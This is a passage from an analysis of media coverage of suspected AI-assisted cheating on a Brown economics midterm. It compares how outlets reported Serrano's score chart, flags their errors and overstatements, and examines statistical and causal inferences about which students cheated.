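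That is a good defense for a student who used a chatbot on homework in a course with no AI policy. It doesn't apply to Serrano's midterm, because the exam was closed-book whatever the syllabus said about AI.

Brown's code also gives professors some responsibility by urging them to avoid assessments that make forbidden help easy to get. Doyle made a similar point in the interview, borrowing Littman's comparison that students now have the equivalent of the answer key in an envelope in their desk. An unsupervised closed-book exam depends on nobody opening the envelope. That doesn't excuse the students who did, but it is a good reason not to set such an exam again.

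### The rules for the next year

Serrano has decided to give up take-home exams and stop counting homework, so his marks will come from supervised work and he is less likely to have to work out afterward who cheated. Princeton has gone further and required supervision at all in-person exams since July 1, 2026.

The new rules have drawbacks. The AI committee warns that even an exam of several hours is too short for extended problem-solving, and students will have less immediate reason to do the weekly homework.

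## How did the media present the chart in July 2026?

Most outlets reported the exam scores correctly. They made more mistakes in drawing conclusions from them, and few printed Brown's side.

### How the story spread

The Brown Daily Herald published *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams* (2026) on April 20, before the final, and no national outlet seems to have followed it up for two months. The story became international news on June 28, when El País published Pascual's interview with Serrano. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted the opening of the El País article in *AI cheating on math econ at Brown* (2026) by the end of June. Fortune ran Gioino's interview with Serrano on the evening of June 29. GoLocalProv, a local outlet, had published *“Massive Cheating” in Brown University Class, Alleges Professor* by July 1. The Chronicle of Higher Education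 published its interview on July 6, according to The College Fix.

Inside Higher Ed published Whitford's article and chart on July 8, and people were sharing the chart that morning. Samantha Hancox-Li posted it on Bluesky and Brendan Nyhan posted it on X. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, also posted about the case on X. The technology press began covering the case that day too. *Suspecting AI cheating, Ivy League prof ordered an in-person final* (Greenhalgh, 2026), an academic's link to the Ars Technica article, is dated July 8. TechSpot, The Next Web, CTech and FlowingData followed on July 9, and Notebookcheck and Slashdot on July 10.

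Media attention then turned to Brown. Serrano criticized the university in The Free Press on July 12, and Fox News published *Ivy League professor rips university for lackluster response* (2026) the next day. Svrluga's Washington Post article appeared that week, and another site reprinted it on July 16.

### What the chart added

By July 6, El País and Fortune had between them reported both averages and the numbers of perfect scores, absent students and students who failed. These figures were enough for the "50%" headlines, and Ars Technica could have written its headline ten days earlier. CTech and Notebookcheck did not mention the chart. To some extent, the chart gave editors a reason to run numbers that were already public.

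But the chart also showed that scores fell for 58 of the 59 students. The averages alone couldn't show how widespread the fall was.

Writers also discussed individual students in the chart. Aftermath picked out S52, who fell from 100 to 19, and S54, who fell from 100 to 16.5. FlowingData told students to learn to think deeply, except for student number one, who could "carry on." Riley MacLeod of Aftermath liked S22, whose scores of 55 and 59 looked to MacLeod like the honest work of someone "way over their head." That reading is probably wrong, because S22 scored higher than almost two-thirds of the class on the final.

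Whitford's article gave the number of absent students and the averages from earlier years, but the chart, which people could share without the article, showed neither. Nyhan added the absences to his post. Hancox-Li concluded that nearly everyone had cheated, and wrote that this conclusion came from "just looking at this chart."

### How the headlines worded it

Inside Higher Ed wrote that Serrano "suspects" a majority of his class. Svrluga's headline used "suspected," and Fox News called the cheating "alleged." This wording was right in July, when the public evidence was one professor's account of scores and matching proofs. According to Serrano, 53 of the 86 students have since admitted using AI, which supports his suspicion about a majority.

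TechSpot wrote that the chart "exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams." That claim is too strong because it treats the cause as settled and generalizes from one class at one university.

The Next Web's headline refers to a professor's "proof of mass AI cheating," but the article's first sentence says that he "suspects" it. The article ends by claiming that if you take the AI away, "half the apparent knowledge goes with it." This attributes the whole score gap to AI use on the midterm, although around half of the gap comes from an unusually low average on the final.

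Media reports cited the 50% figure most often. It appears in a headline in Notebookcheck's *University professor switches to in-person exams amid AI cheating concerns* and in the text of CTech's *AI cheating scandal at Brown University exposes challenge facing higher education*. Both articles were fairly careful about the cause. CTech, for example, wrote that the professor "believes" chatbots were largely responsible.

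Pascual interviewed Serrano but still presented the fraud as fact, writing that Serrano had "detected a massive fraud," with "conclusive evidence." In the English edition's headline, Serrano "denounces" the fraud, which in English implies that the fraud is real. The verb may be a literal translation of the Spanish *denuncia*, which in a news headline often means only that someone has reported or alleged something.

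### Checking the coverage against the data

The table compares ten articles that came out with the chart or after it. A dash means the article's text doesn't mention the chart.

| Outlet or writer | Who made the chart? | Mentions the 27 absent students? | Gives past averages? | Suspicion or proof? | Brown's reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside Higher Ed | Its own chart | Yes | Midterm and final | Suspicion | Yes |
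| Aftermath | Cites the article, names no maker | Yes | Midterm and final | Mixes them | No |
| TechSpot | Serrano (wrong) | Yes | Midterm and final | Mixes them | No |
| FlowingData | Whitford | No | No | "It seems" | No |
| The Next Web | – | Yes | Midterm | Mixes them | No |
| CTech | – | Yes | Midterm | Suspicion | No |
| Notebookcheck | – | Yes | Midterm | Suspicion | No |
| Tom's Hardware | Cites the article, names no maker | Yes | Midterm | Suspicion | No |
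| The Decoder | Inside Higher Ed | Yes | Midterm | Mixes them | No |
| Svrluga | – | Yes, all as dropouts | Midterm | Suspicion | Yes |

Nine of the ten articles mention both the absent students and the usual midterm range. The tenth, from FlowingData, is only a short post about the chart.

Past averages for the final are a bigger omission. Only three articles mention that no earlier final had averaged below 65. CTech and The Decoder call the result a record low but give no figure for comparison. A reader who knows the usual range for the midterm but not for the final can see that 96 was too high, but not how far below normal 48.6 was. That reader could easily blame the whole difference between the two scores on cheating in March.

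The worst omission is Brown's reply. In the table, only Whitford and Svrluga quote the university's spokesman on the case. Gioino's earlier article also has a statement from Brown, which Fortune added after publication. Most of the others repeated Serrano's complaint that Brown had done little, or left out the university's response. TechSpot also repeated his suspicion that the academic code committee would just run the exams through AI detectors. These articles didn't tell readers that, according to Brown, Serrano hadn't supplied the details it needed to open cases. Tom's Hardware wrote that the university seemed ready to review each case, but the committee had only asked Serrano for individual complaints.

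Pascual printed a more serious accusation from Serrano, who told him that Brown gives students the benefit of the doubt partly because wealthy families with children there make generous donations. The article includes no response from Brown to this, and no evidence for it beyond Serrano's remark that he had seen it happen before.

TechSpot, CTech and Notebookcheck also call the professor Robert instead of Roberto, and CTech counts nine Ivy League universities instead of eight. Notebookcheck presents several of Pascual's sentences about enrollment as Serrano's own "justification" for moving the final. These smaller errors don't affect the argument, but they suggest that outlets were quickly rewriting one another's reports.

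### Were only two students honest?

TechSpot inferred that only S1 and S22 "probably took the tests without AI," because they were the only students whose two scores were within 10 percent of each other. Tom's Hardware mentioned the similar scores in its headline without making that inference, so the headline is true.

The inference assumes that an honest student gets about the same score twice. Honest students often don't, even on two supervised exams. Imagine a class where nobody cheats, both exams average 75, and scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Let the two sets of scores correlate at 0.74, as Chan and Ahn found for in-person exams. The difference between a student's two scores then has a standard deviation of:

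15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.74)) ≈ 11 points

Ten percent of 75 is 7.5 points. The differences vary so much that only about half the class would have two scores within 7.5 points of each other, so by TechSpot's reasoning the other half would be under suspicion.

Even fewer honest students would have similar scores on both exams if the second exam were harder. If the same students lost 15 points on average because they had less time and more material to cover, fewer than one in four would have similar scores. Serrano's three-hour limit made some drop of this kind likely for everyone.

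A small gap doesn't prove honesty either. A student who used ChatGPT in March but also knew the subject well could have scored 95 both times. S1's scores are good evidence that S1 had mastered the course by May, but they can't show how S1 worked at home. It would be uncharitable to read anything else into them.

TechSpot's number could still be roughly right, but the chart isn't a reason to believe it. The number implies that 57 of the 59 students used AI. Serrano reports that 53 students in the whole class admitted using AI, so even if all 53 were among the 59, at least four more would have to have used it without admitting it.

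### Was it the largest case in the Ivy League?

Pascual called the case "the biggest known scandal at Brown and in the entire Ivy League." He didn't limit the claim to cheating with AI, and as written it is almost certainly false. In 2012, Harvard suspected 125 students of improper collaboration on a take-home exam, according to Lewis & Clark's *Professor’s research on cheating sheds light on Harvard scandal* (2012). That is more than twice Serrano's "at least 50," and more than the 86 students who took his midterm. Harvard only suspected its 125 students, but the Brown figure in June was also one professor's estimate.

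Gioino narrowed the claim to the largest known *AI-assisted* scandal, which excludes the Harvard case because it came ten years before ChatGPT. She credited the claim to El País, but Pascual's article names no other case and gives no numbers from other universities, so it can't support a ranking.

The word "known" also matters a lot, because much forbidden AI use probably never becomes known. At least a quarter of Princeton seniors admitted to such use in the 2025 survey. Princeton Alumni Weekly also spoke to a Princeton student, Pranjal Modi, who was shocked by the high average on a take-home exam in an advanced engineering class and strongly suspected AI. Nobody has published the scores from that class. If its professor had followed up with a supervised exam and sent the results to a reporter, the class might have become a known case comparable to Serrano's.

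Gioino's version may well be true, since no one has pointed to a larger AI case on a single Ivy League exam. But it mostly reflects that Serrano counted and went public, while other professors with similar suspicions may have done neither.

Later versions were less cautious. By August 1, Mugglehead had run the claim as a headline without the word "known," *‘Largest AI cheating scandal in Ivy League history’* (2026). The AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor kept "known" but presented the ranking as fact. The entry classes the case as one in which AI caused actual harm, through a "violation of rights and harm to the community," and lists "business" as the affected group, which is odd for an economics exam. The page carries a disclaimer that the information should not be reported as the OECD's official view. Anyone using the database to count AI incidents could still easily mistake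 the entry for an independent finding, rather than a machine's summary of news articles that rely on Serrano.

### Who did people blame?

Many people blamed the students. MacLeod told them to "have some self-respect." Jerry Coyne, the biologist who writes Why Evolution Is True, thought excusing them amounted to telling students that cheating is fine if they can get away with it. He was replying to P.Z. Myers, who had written on Pharyngula that he couldn't blame his own students for taking advantage of online exams during the pandemic.

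Greenhalgh had always believed in adapting assessments instead of policing students, but found this case "untenable" and quoted the passage about the 22 students with perfect scores who never took the final.

Others blamed Serrano for setting the exam. The Brown psychologist Joachim Krueger (2026) did so in April, before anyone had seen the final results, in *Response to ‘After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams’*. He found it ironic that students had made a "sucker" of a game theorist. He argued that people respond to incentives, so a professor who wants a course without cheating should design one in which students gain nothing by cheating, and leave morality out of it.

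In a hypothetical example of his point, a student would score 75 honestly, 97 with a chatbot, and zero if caught. A student who cares only about the expected mark would do better by cheating if the chance of being caught is below about 23 percent, because 0.77 × 97 is about 75. Most students would guess that their chance of being caught was much lower than that on an unsupervised exam with a pledge as the only safeguard.

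Krueger is right about the design of the exam, but incentives don't fully explain what the students did. Every student had roughly the same opportunity to cheat, and 33 of the 86 are not known to have admitted cheating. Some of them may have kept their word just because they had given it. It's also possible to think both that the exam was a mistake and that the students who cheated on it did something wrong.

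Serrano had offered to keep the midterm if scores on the final matched. Myers called this a "phony deal" because, he said, any professor should have known that they wouldn't match. But Serrano had told the class that he expected a mismatch.

On Slashdot, some readers blamed universities for selling degrees to people who would rather not attend the classes. One saw no problem, saying the students had cheated on their homework and then failed the real test, "so the system worked!" Several people there and on Coyne's blog wanted oral exams. A Slashdot reader suggested asking each student three minutes of questions on the written exam and using the result to scale the mark, which would take the professor five hours for 100 students.

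A smaller group wanted universities to teach with AI. One Slashdot reader imagined a personal AI tutor that would adjust its pace to each student's progress. A commenter at Tom's Hardware proposed harder projects in which students could use any tool, followed by questions in person to check that they understood their own work. Another wrote that graduates with no experience of AI would be at a disadvantage at work. That may be true, but Serrano's exam was meant to test whether students could construct a proof themselves.
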